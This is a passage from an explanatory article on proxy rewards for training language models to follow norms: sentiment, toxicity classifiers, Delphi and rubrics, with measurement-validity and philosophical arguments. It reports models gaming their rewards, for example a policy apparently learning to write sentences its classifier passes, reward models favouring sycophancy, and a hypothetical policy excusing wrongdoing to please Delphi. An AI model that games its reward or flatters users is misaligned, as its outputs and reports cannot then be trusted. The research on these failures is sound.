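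The effects on finished language models can be large. For *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) took 742 books from Goodreads, with ten readers' reviews of each. They had five language models write up to ten reviews per book from the title alone, and a sentiment classifier classified each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books with an average sentiment score above 0.95, which with ten reviews means all were positive.

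| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, before fine-tuning | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 fine-tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, fine-tuned with human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Telling the models to write as a particular person reduced the figure to 58.1% for Llama-2-chat, but only to 97.6% for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the problem to training with human preferences. Vicuna's results show that imitating examples can also cause much of it, and Llama-2-chat differs from Vicuna in more than the use of a reward, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the reward's effect. All five models date from early 2024 or before, and current ones may be more critical.

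Reward models that accept negative words for "the worst thing ever" can still lead to unanimous praise in reviews, because a request for a review leaves the tone open and even a mild preference can then determine it. Suppose 70% of the original model's reviews are positive, and the reward model scores a positive review 0.375 points above a negative one. That corresponds to labellers preferring the positive review 59% of the time. Under the formula for the best policy, with $\beta = 0.1$, 99% of the trained model's reviews will be positive. The small effect of tone in *SEAL* therefore does not guarantee a small effect after training.

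Someone who asks about a book that divided its readers will learn nothing of the division.

### Correcting a learned reward

To counter labellers' possible preference for longer answers, Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
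| Correlation of reward with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of the reward model, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the reward model, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On general questions, balancing removed the preference for length but left the reward model barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little else. On dialogue, accuracy fell by 7 points and the preference for length stayed. Augmenting the training data worked better, with no loss of accuracy on any of the three datasets and correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. Revel and colleagues propose labelling answers for other features, such as sentiment and eloquence, and balancing for those too, but they did not test this. Their proposal would also depend on sentiment labels that different language models agree on.

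A reward model can also be edited after training. Fein and colleagues compared its internal state, a long list of numbers $h$, for long and short versions of the same correct answers. The average difference gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one, and subtracting that direction removes much of the information about length:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

When the edited models chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for expressing doubt but failed for sycophancy, because weakening the reward for agreeing with mistaken users also weakened it for agreeing with users who were right. Length can be measured from the answer alone, but detecting undeserved agreement requires determining whether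 the user is correct.

Changing how the reward model learns may help more with sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that separates the causes of a preference from features that merely accompany it. In a test with sycophantic opening phrases, a standard reward model's performance dropped by 11.4 points on the kinds of data it was trained on, while the new model's performance dropped much less.

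*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward made of named criteria with visible weights. The researchers fitted the weights to choices that the language model Gemma made by following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it to a penalty, and the reward then depended much less on whether users said they liked the content under discussion. Developers can make this correction only for faults they have thought to name.

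Removing one fault can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a leading reward model and added a penalty for length. The strongest penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left both unchanged. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already penalise.

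A length penalty might also favour taking the user's side. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter on average, perhaps because explaining tactfully what someone did wrong takes longer. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

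They also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the fault elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the original model is likely to write, and a fixed collection may not show that. To check a correction, developers have to optimise a model against the corrected reward, then measure the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on such corrections, and none reported enough of these measurements to show that its correction had worked.

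## Does rewarding non-toxic or norm-following text directly work better?

Developers can train a classifier to recognise norm-breaking or abusive text and base the reward on its output. This reward is still a proxy, because the classifier makes mistakes, but it is based on conduct, unlike rewards for happy words, hearts, warmth or length.

### Punishing sentences that break a norm

Peng and colleagues rewarded norm-following text directly, using the norm classifier developed from *Goofus & Gallant*. They first trained the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 445 sentences from plot summaries of science-fiction films and television shows. Then they gave it one sentence at a time, let it write up to 60 tokens and cut the result at the first full stop. If the classifier labelled the new sentence non-normative, they increased the training loss.

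They published two versions of the method, and the equations differ. In the earlier one, *Fine-Tuning a Transformer-Based Language Model to Avoid Generating Non-Normative Text*, the loss for a sentence $s$ of $n$ predicted words is

$$\text{loss}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j -\log p(y_j) \;+\; r(s), \qquad r(s) = (1-\text{norm}(s))\,\rho\,(1-0.05\,i)$$

Here $p(y_j)$ is the probability the model gives the target word $y_j$, and $\text{norm}(s)$ is 1 for normative or neutral text and 0 for non-normative text. The number $\rho$ sets the strength of the punishment, which shrinks a little with each training round $i$.

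Taken literally, this punishment has no effect on what the model learns from a sentence. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, but $r(s)$ is a fixed number from a separate program, so changing the weights doesn't affect it.

The final version instead makes the punishment a positive multiple of the word loss. This affects training, but only by changing the size of each step. Training still makes the target words more likely, and a punishment strengthens this effect. The result therefore depends on where the target words come from, but the paper's description is ambiguous. Peng and colleagues call them the "ground truth", which normally means human-written text, yet they define $s$ as the sentence that GPT-2 wrote.

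| Loss for a punished sentence | Source of the target words | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive multiple of the word loss | The model's own sentence | The norm-breaking sentence becomes more likely |
| Positive multiple of the word loss | The next sentence in the human-written plot | The human sentence becomes more likely, at the expense of alternatives |
| Negative multiple of the word loss | The model's own sentence | The norm-breaking sentence becomes less likely |

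The last row is what a standard policy-gradient method would do, and Peng and colleagues describe their method as one. Non-normative text became rarer in their tests, so the code probably didn't follow the first row. The middle row fits the phrase "ground truth" and could also have worked, because wherever the model wrote something bad, it would be trained more heavily on what the human author had written there. But plot summaries contain plenty of shooting and betrayal, so the benefit would depend on the corpus. Confirming which row is right would require the code.

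Later work makes the direction explicit. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) first locates toxic tokens in the training data and then uses

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{other tokens}} \log p \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{toxic tokens}} \log p$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The plus sign means that training lowers the probability of the toxic tokens. The paper reports that merely leaving those tokens out was not enough, because the model could still learn from toxic content that the search had missed.

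### What people thought of the results

Crowd workers judged the final models' sentences on three kinds of text. *Plotto* is a book of stock plots.

| Prompts | Test size | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 50 | 58% | 23% | 60% |
| *Plotto* plots | 50 | 73% | 53% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 300 | 27% | 18% | 31% |

If each percentage was calculated from the number of sentences shown, the margins of error for the falls are about 18 percentage points for everyday stories, 19 for *Plotto* and 7 for science fiction. All three falls exceed their margins, though the *Plotto* one only barely does. This is better evidence than any sentiment experiment offers, because people judged the target itself. However, more than half of the *Plotto* continuations still broke a norm after training.

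On science fiction, the classifier gave a rosier picture than the crowd workers. By its count, the non-normative share of 1,000 continuations fell from 35.1% to 15.7%, a relative fall of 55%. Some gap is unsurprising, but this one is in the wrong direction for a classifier that simply makes random mistakes. Let $h$ be the true share of norm-breaking sentences, $a$ the share of them that the classifier catches and $b$ the share of acceptable sentences that it wrongly flags. Then

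$$\text{flagged share} = a\,h + b\,(1-h)$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay the same during training, the flagged share changes by $(a-b)$ times the change in $h$, which can't be more than the change in $h$. A classifier with steady error rates would therefore understate the improvement. Here, the flagged share fell by 19.4 percentage points, while the crowd workers' figure fell by 8.3.

One explanation is that the policy partly learned to write sentences that the classifier passes. The classifier's figure was 8.5 points above the workers' before training and 2.6 points below it afterwards. A less worrying possibility is that the workers made random mistakes, which would shrink the fall in their figures by the same formula. The samples also differed, although chance alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Checking the classifier against people on the trained policy's sentences would help decide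 between these explanations. The published 82% agreement on generated science fiction comes from sentences that GPT-2 wrote before this training.

The reward also treats neutral text as favourably as good conduct, so a policy can avoid punishment by writing neutral sentences, such as one saying that somebody left the station. The classifier also labels each sentence without its context. It labelled the generated sentence "So he'd decided to do it for her" as normative, though "it" could be a harmless chore or a murder, depending on the preceding sentence.

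Peng and colleagues used no KL penalty, but they limited how much the model changed by training for few rounds and, in the best run, freezing 11 of its 12 attention blocks. Their results therefore come from fairly light optimisation, where even an imperfect proxy has a good chance of helping.

They also ran the procedure with SentiWordNet, penalising GPT-2 for words that the list scores as negative. On 80 *Plotto* prompts, the average negativity score fell from 0.302 to 0.233. With single-word prompts such as "He", it fell only from 0.193 to 0.176. Nobody judged whether these sentences followed norms any better, and there is little reason to expect that they did, because the word list agreed with the norm classifier at close to chance level.

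### Low toxicity covers less of the target

Toxicity classifiers are easier to find than norm classifiers. The most widely used is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on people's labels of online comments. Jigsaw defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Avoiding such language is a real norm, but only a small part of the target. For example, the sentence about Colin's cheating contains nothing rude, and a blackmail letter can also be polite.

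Training is very effective within that range. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings from the web. Each opening's toxicity score is that of its most toxic continuation.

| Method | Average worst score | Chance of a toxic continuation | Variety of word pairs | Perplexity |
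|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.385 | 25.4% | 0.87 | 25.6 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 0.80 | 12.5 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 0.76 | 21.6 |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Lower perplexity usually counts as better because it suggests fluent writing, but here the text is also less varied, so the trained models may have become blander too.

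A model rewarded only for non-toxic text could get the maximum reward by replacing every insult with an unrelated harmless phrase such as "Good morning". A developer who wants to rewrite abusive comments has to guard against this explicitly. *Text Detoxification* (2025) does so by combining a classifier's probability that the new text is non-toxic with a score for how well it preserves the original meaning.

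### When most of the alarms are false

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021) detoxified a model with 1.4 billion parameters to test whether toxicity scores match human judgement. They removed toxic documents from its training data, discarded toxic outputs and steered its internal states as it generated text, but didn't use reinforcement learning. Combining the three methods cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 87% to 8% after toxic prompts, and from 44% to 1% after harmless ones.

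Human raters confirmed that average toxicity had fallen. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts really are toxic. If only 0.5% of outputs are toxic, that share falls to 31%, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

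This is still a serious problem for a reward, because a policy that had already stopped producing most of its toxic text could raise its score further only by avoiding false alarms, which here would mean no longer mentioning gay people. Over-optimisation can therefore begin simply because the easy improvements are finished, even without strange text such as the wedding stories.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traced the false positives to the labelled data. Many annotators don't know African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so the names of those groups appear more often in texts labelled toxic. A detoxified model learns to avoid the dialect and the names along with the abuse.

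They tested four methods on GPT-2, again without reinforcement learning. Steering the model's internal states multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that named minority groups. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With another method, which had adjustable strength, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models' continuations drifted off topic more when the opening was in African-American English.

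Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern for dialect, and for text about women and ethnic minorities. They also showed that a developer could easily miss this pattern. They proved that a filter that accepts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of a model's outputs can't raise the model's loss on a document of $n$ tokens by more than $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ per token. For a 100-token document and an acceptance rate of 25%, the limit is 0.014 per token, which is barely noticeable, and it holds even if the filter flags every text about actresses.

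These experiments are from 2021 and used toxicity classifiers. Reward models trained on human preferences have a similar problem, even though they take in far more than rudeness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of these models on 1,843 pairs of answers. They used hand-written rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. When someone asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher, but when the same question was in the dialect, it gave the higher score to the answer that supplied a PIN.

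All 17 models also scored the original answers higher than the translated ones. This may partly reflect stilted translation, as earlier tests had rated the naturalness of one set of the translation rules at 3 out of 5. On texts that people had written in both varieties, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored the dialect significantly higher. Mire and colleagues scored these texts without a prompt, which is an unusual use of a reward model. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general bias against the dialect.

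According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective, the tool behind much of this work, will close after 31 December 2026, and users will get no help moving to another tool. Anyone repeating an earlier experiment after that will need saved scores or a substitute, and a substitute will produce different false positives.

### Delphi, a model of moral judgement

A classifier trained on one comic strip or on rude comments learns from only a narrow range of moral situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) tried to cover more with Delphi, a model that takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". Delphi has 11 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers, most of them derived from the rules of thumb in *Social Chemistry 101*.

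A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched the workers' verdicts on 92.8% of new examples, against 79.5% for GPT-4 given no examples. Delphi also handles some changes of context well. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to please a child as still wrong, and killing one to save a child as okay.

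The same paper makes a rare direct comparison between a moral proxy and a sentiment proxy. A GPT-2 model wrote several candidates for each sentence of a short story, and Delphi picked the most morally positive. Human judges rated 100 stories for qualities such as care, fairness and loyalty, and for whether the characters ended up better or worse off. Delphi's stories scored 12% to 31% higher than the strongest alternative, with no loss in writing quality. The alternatives included stories chosen with the help of a sentiment classifier.

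Selecting text with a model that scores conduct led to better conduct than selecting it with one that scores mood, at least in very short stories. But choosing among a few candidates is mild optimisation, and the experiment did not train the story-writing model to find Delphi's weak points.

### Delphi as a reward in text games

Text adventure games, in which a player types commands and a program describes what happens, provide a stronger test. Some of these games give players points for bad behaviour, such as breaking into a house in *Zork*. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang et al., 2022) used 25 text adventure games in which annotators had marked harmful acts, and tried Delphi in different roles.

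Their main agent used it before play began. A small language model learned to suggest commands by imitating records of earlier games, and its loss for each command was

$$\text{loss} = \lambda\,(1 - P(\text{bad}))\times(\text{word loss})$$

If Delphi gave a 90% probability that a command was bad, the model learned from it with a tenth of the usual weight. This reduces the word loss for bad text instead of increasing it, so the model gets less practice in suggesting theft but isn't actively pushed away from it. The agent then learned from the game's points which suggestions to follow.

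The other agents in this table changed one part of that design. Lower harm scores are better.

| Use of Delphi | Harm score | Share of available points won | Harm per percentage point won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces practice on bad commands | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| As above, and a penalty in the game reward | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |
| As above, and adjusts the choice of command (no penalty) | 1.33 | 3.54% | 0.38 |
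| Reversed, to encourage bad commands | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |

Adding Delphi's disapproval to the reward made the agent worse at the game and more harmful. It did as much harm per point won as the agent trained on reversed verdicts. Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training, caused by learning two competing objectives at once. The penalty also came from a smaller version of Delphi, with under a billion parameters, so less accurate verdicts may also have contributed.

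A further run used the annotators' own harm labels instead of Delphi to adjust the choice of command. Harm fell to 0.45, with 3.52% of points won. A perfect judge could therefore have prevented about two thirds of the harm that remained with Delphi, so most of that harm came from errors in Delphi's verdicts.

"Perfect" here means agreement with the labels in the games' code. Crowd workers who read 210 of the labelled scenes in context agreed with those labels about whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time. Every agent won less than 4% of the available points, so the agents saw only a small part of each game.

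### Good reasons for terrible acts

Delphi's sensitivity to context is a problem if its verdicts are used as a reward. Adding "to save a child" can rightly change a verdict from bad to acceptable, but other pleasant-sounding clauses may do so wrongly. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that people can reason through but Delphi may get wrong. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi soon after it went online in October 2021, and that disclaimers were added to the website within days. Delphi also judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion.

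A policy trained to score well with Delphi would have the same incentive as those visitors and would make far more attempts. It might keep writing about Colin's cheating and add that the prize money paid for his grandmother's operation. As with a sentiment reward, a happy outcome would excuse the act, but the failure would be harder to spot because the text would look like moral reasoning.

The team revised Delphi in two ways. For Delphi+, they took about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had people correct the wrong answers. In a test of whether the model's answers were consistent with various groups having basic human rights, the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

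The second revision, a hybrid system, tackles excuses more directly. It splits a query into parts, so that "mass genocide for greater good" yields "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi judges the whole query, some paraphrases and each part. Written rules such as "do not kill" supply further verdicts. The system then links the verdicts that contradict each other and looks for

$$\max \;\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}\Big), \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

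where $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it. The term $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of two contradictory verdicts. Delphi's verdicts on the whole query and its paraphrases have a weight $w_i$ of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. A majority vote among the surviving verdicts gives the answer. For the genocide query, the positive verdict on "achieve a greater good" loses to the negative ones.

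The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. That trade-off is reasonable for a reward, because training pushes the policy towards difficult cases. But the improvement is modest and comes from queries that people had already thought of. Developers who used Delphi as a reward would probably have to repeat the fix on each new policy's outputs.

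In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) also question what Delphi learned, because its training data mixes moral judgements with medical, religious and political ones. Delphi labels drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, which is good advice but not really a moral judgement. Its answers advise against coffee for both pregnant women and Mormons, though the reason is medical in one case and religious in the other. A reward based on these judgements would not distinguish imprudent acts from unkind ones. The descriptions of situations also leave out most of the circumstances, and people can judge a dilemma differently in virtual reality than in writing.

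High agreement on held-out examples is weak evidence about any of this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers mainly test whether models match human verdicts on carefully chosen scenarios. A judge can do well on such scenarios and still fail on the unusual ones that a policy finds.

### Written principles and rubrics

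Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model apply it. An early version of this approach used no reward. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI wrote positions on eight sensitive topics, such as that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They trained versions of GPT-3 to imitate just 80 example answers consistent with these positions.

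Human raters, who didn't know which model had written what, found that the outputs matched the positions better, especially for the largest models. Perspective's toxicity scores also fell. The training never used these scores, so they can still serve as a check, and their fall is more informative than it would be for a model trained to lower them. To test whether any good prose would have had the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The control models' scores fell too, but by less.

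The method did not remove every prejudice. When asked to describe Muslims, the largest original model most often produced a word associated with Islamism. The trained model most often produced "heterosexual", a less hostile but equally odd description.

Developers turn principles into a reward by having a strong model compare outputs against them, then training a reward model on the comparisons. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) did this with deliberately inverted principles to generate toxic data. The strong model ranked responses by both toxicity and coherence, but optimising against the resulting reward model still led to what the paper calls "semantic collapse", and the researchers had to add a way of stabilising the training. The reward model evidently failed to preserve coherence once the policy moved away from the ranked responses. The paper attributes the collapse to the sharp, uneven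 rewards that hostile principles create, so ordinary principles may be less fragile.

A rubric makes the principles more specific. It lists criteria for a response, a judge model decides which ones the response meets, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Colin tells a chatbot how he won his prize, and the developers have written three criteria. These replies are invented.

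| Reply to Colin | Says that copying was wrong (3) | Suggests a way to put it right (2) | Is friendly (1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody copies now and then. Enjoy your prize!" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "That was unfair to the others. You should own up." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| "Copying is wrong, and you could always own up, but what a win, champion!" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The rubric is much better than a reward for friendliness, which would rank the first reply above the second. But it gives the highest score to a reply that mentions the fault and then celebrates it. The developers could add a criterion against congratulating cheats, but training would then push the policy towards wording that the criterion misses.

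The empathy reward from *PERM* works much like a small rubric. Shi and colleagues did a single training run with it. The model's empathy improved, but its general knowledge and honesty under pressure, which none of the criteria checked, got worse.

Explicit criteria at least make faults easier to find and fix, as with the weight in *From Constitutions to Control* that wrongly favoured sycophancy. A developer who found the same fault in a toxicity classifier or in Delphi would have to collect new labels and retrain the model.

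## Can a measurable attribute stand in for a norm at all?

Better classifiers and rubrics correct some faults of a sentiment reward, but they don't settle whether a score can capture a norm at all. According to an old argument in philosophy, feeling may be the right thing to measure after all. Newer arguments raise doubts about scoring any attribute of a text, and some raise doubts about people's preferences too.

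### Whose feelings count?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people tell virtue from vice by feeling and not by reason alone. A developer could build a case for sentiment rewards on this view:

1. People judge conduct through feelings of approval and disapproval.
2. Approval is a kind of pleasure, and disapproval a kind of unease.
3. A program can detect pleasure and unease in text.
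4. So a program that detects them is gathering evidence about conduct.

Hume accepted the first two steps. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that he meant the pleasure of an observer who considers someone's character while setting self-interest aside. Colin's sentence refers to his own pleasure rather than such an observer's, so that pleasure is not a sign of moral approval.

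Hume's view therefore supports only one of the four meanings of "positive sentiment", approval, and only when the person approving is well placed to judge. He noticed that we sympathise more with people who resemble us or live nearby, yet we don't think a trait becomes less admirable with distance. He explained that we judge from a "common point of view", imagining how the conduct feels to each person who deals with the one we are judging. In Colin's case, those people include the neighbour he copied from and the pupils who studied for the prize. We also discount luck, so we still approve of a man's generosity when he is in prison and can't help anyone.

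Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we don't share a stranger's anger just because we see it, and that we tend to side against it until we learn its cause. Suppose a story says that Nadia shouted at her brother and threw him out of the flat. A sentiment classifier will probably give this a low score whatever her brother did. A reader who learns that he had been stealing from their mother may think Nadia was right. Smith applied a similar test to our own conduct in a passage reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*. He has us imagine a fair judge looking at what we did, and approve of it if we can share that judge's approval.

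By these standards, a user who taps a heart on a message is a poor judge of it, because it was written to please that user. Reddit readers who vote on other people's quarrels are better judges because they have no stake in the outcome, although they hear only one side. Hume also gives a reason to prefer people's verdicts to their measured emotions: when we cannot correct our feelings, we correct our language instead. A woman who adores her brother can say that he behaved badly while still feeling warmly towards him, but an emotion detector would pick up only the warmth.

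Happy text may still be indirect evidence of good conduct. Hume thought that every virtue is agreeable or useful, either to the person who has it or to others, so good conduct should tend to leave people happier. This may be why sentiment and norms had a weak positive correlation in the comic strip. But Hume made an exception for what he called artificial virtues, such as honesty about property and keeping promises. These depend on conventions that benefit society as a whole, and a single honest act can do harm, as when someone repays a loan to a lender who will ruin himself with the money. A sentence about the repayment needn't mention anyone who gains from the convention.

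If that is right, sentiment should track kindness better than it tracks honesty or fairness. As a first test, researchers could take the comic-strip panels that crowd workers labelled with 27 principles and calculate the correlation between sentiment and each principle.

Hume's readers disagree about what a moral judgement is. Some think it is a factual claim that a suitably placed observer would approve of a trait, which researchers could in principle test by asking such observers. Others think it expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. The disagreement matters less when the target is one group's standard, because what a group condemns is an ordinary fact on either view. However, many philosophers have concluded from Hume that facts alone never establish what ought to happen. If they are right, even a perfect survey of a group would leave open whether a language model should follow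 that group's standard.

### Does sentiment measure norm-following?

Social scientists often study things they can't observe directly, such as social class. They call these constructs and infer them from things they can observe, such as income. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea to computing and distinguished it from reliability, which means getting similar results from similar inputs. A word list used to score sentences is perfectly reliable, since it always gives the same sentence the same score, but that score can still be wrong.

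They describe seven aspects of validity and stress that each is a matter of degree. Four matter most when sentiment is used to measure norm-following.

| Aspect | What it requires | How sentiment does |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Covers the whole concept and nothing else | Badly: it leaves out promises and consent, and includes illness and bad weather |
| Convergent validity | Agrees with sound measures of the same concept | Weakly: the correlation with the comic-strip labels was 0.26 |
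| Discriminant validity | Stays separate from measures of other concepts | Probably badly: it is likely to follow good and bad luck |
| Consequential validity | Has acceptable effects when people use it | Depends on the use |

Convergent validity has received the most attention, including in the comparison where a norm classifier and a word list disagreed on 46.92% of sentences. Testing it means checking whether one measure agrees with another, so the test is only as good as the second measure. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It counts arrests instead of crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that does the same. Two sentiment classifiers can likewise agree closely while neither measures norms correctly.

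Discriminant validity would be cheap to test. The following invented sentences vary Colin's conduct and his luck independently.

| | Good luck | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | Colin copied his neighbour's answers and won the prize. | Colin copied his neighbour's answers and failed the exam. |
| Works honestly | Colin wrote his own answers and won the prize. | Colin wrote his own answers and failed the exam. |

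A valid measure of norm-following would change with a person's conduct but not with their luck. A sentiment score would probably do the opposite, since outcomes such as "won the prize" and "failed the exam" carry most of the feeling. Scoring a few hundred sets of examples that vary conduct and luck separately would show how much each affects the score.

Confusing two concepts in this way has done harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss programs that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The programs predicted each patient's future costs and treated these as a measure of medical need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients often had less access than equally ill white patients. In one program researchers examined, only 18% of the patients chosen were Black.

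The validity of a measure depends partly on the consequences of using it, because a measure can suit one use and not another. A person's standing height is a good guide to the right height for a kitchen worktop, unless the person uses a wheelchair. Sentiment scores suit a shop that wants to sort its reviews, but when they are used as a reward, training changes the texts that will be scored next. Similarly, when some American school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test results, teachers taught to the test.

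Incomplete measures are still often useful. Ranking people's wealth by income correctly puts a chief executive above a barista but misplaces an artist who has a fortune and earns little. A sentiment score may likewise rank a rescue above a murder and misplace only cases like Colin's and Ruth's. Those mistakes would be tolerable in a tool that sorts existing stories, if such cases are rare, but not in a reward, where training makes them common.

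The tests apply equally to the alternatives. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to question the use of language models as judges. A classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* might be quite a valid measure of what one American children's magazine taught between 1995 and 2017, but it is a much less valid measure of "normative behaviour", because people disagree about what that is. Jacobs and Wallach think researchers can still measure a disputed concept if they state which version they mean. They add that many disputes over formulas are really disputes over values, and that the mathematics hides this from the people affected.

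### The same sentence, another setting

"Mina took the last seat on the bus" describes acceptable behaviour if everyone else is already sitting. It describes rude behaviour if a man on crutches has just asked for the seat. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time must give the same label in both settings. If the sentence is acceptable in a share $q$ of the settings where it occurs, then

$$\text{accuracy on that sentence} \le \max(q,\ 1-q)$$

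With $q$ at 60%, no such classifier can be right more than 60% of the time, however much training data it has.

Letting the classifier read the preceding text solves this problem when that text contains the relevant facts, but often they are missing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) mentions automatic moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. The wording may be identical to an insult, and the difference is who is speaking to whom. Developers can supply such facts, but they then have to trust the source. More context also gives a policy more ways to make a bad output look justified, as Delphi's errors showed.

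Groups also differ over the norms themselves. Kirk and colleagues found that most papers with a broad idea of value alignment assume that everyone shares the same values. In at least 13 of the 95 papers they reviewed, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing the principles or judging the outputs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and reports that 79% never define values, 90% treat them as measurable and 91% don't name any group whose values the system should follow.

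In this sample, 82% of papers use preferences to stand in for values, but the share is probably lower across the whole field, because every sampled paper cites at least one of four well-known works about training on human feedback. The annotators also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values.

Switching to another reward model may not bring in different views. Elle's study of seven reward models ranked income groups by how closely their opinions matched each model's. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.91. Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers collect preferences at one time and the finished model continues to reflect those preferences.

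Pluralists reply that a developer can name a group and measure that group's standard, so no single score has to fit every group. This answers the objection for a tool with one community of users, but not for a chatbot that serves everyone, where developers usually pool the judgements of many labellers.

Pooling people's preferences can give arbitrary results. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that training a reward model on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a reply earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another reply. Suppose 70 labellers prefer a joke that demeans a minority, and the other 30, who belong to that minority, prefer a different reply. The joke wins by 70 points to 30.

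| Reply | Rank given by the 70 | Rank given by the 30 | Points without the duller reply | Points with the duller reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
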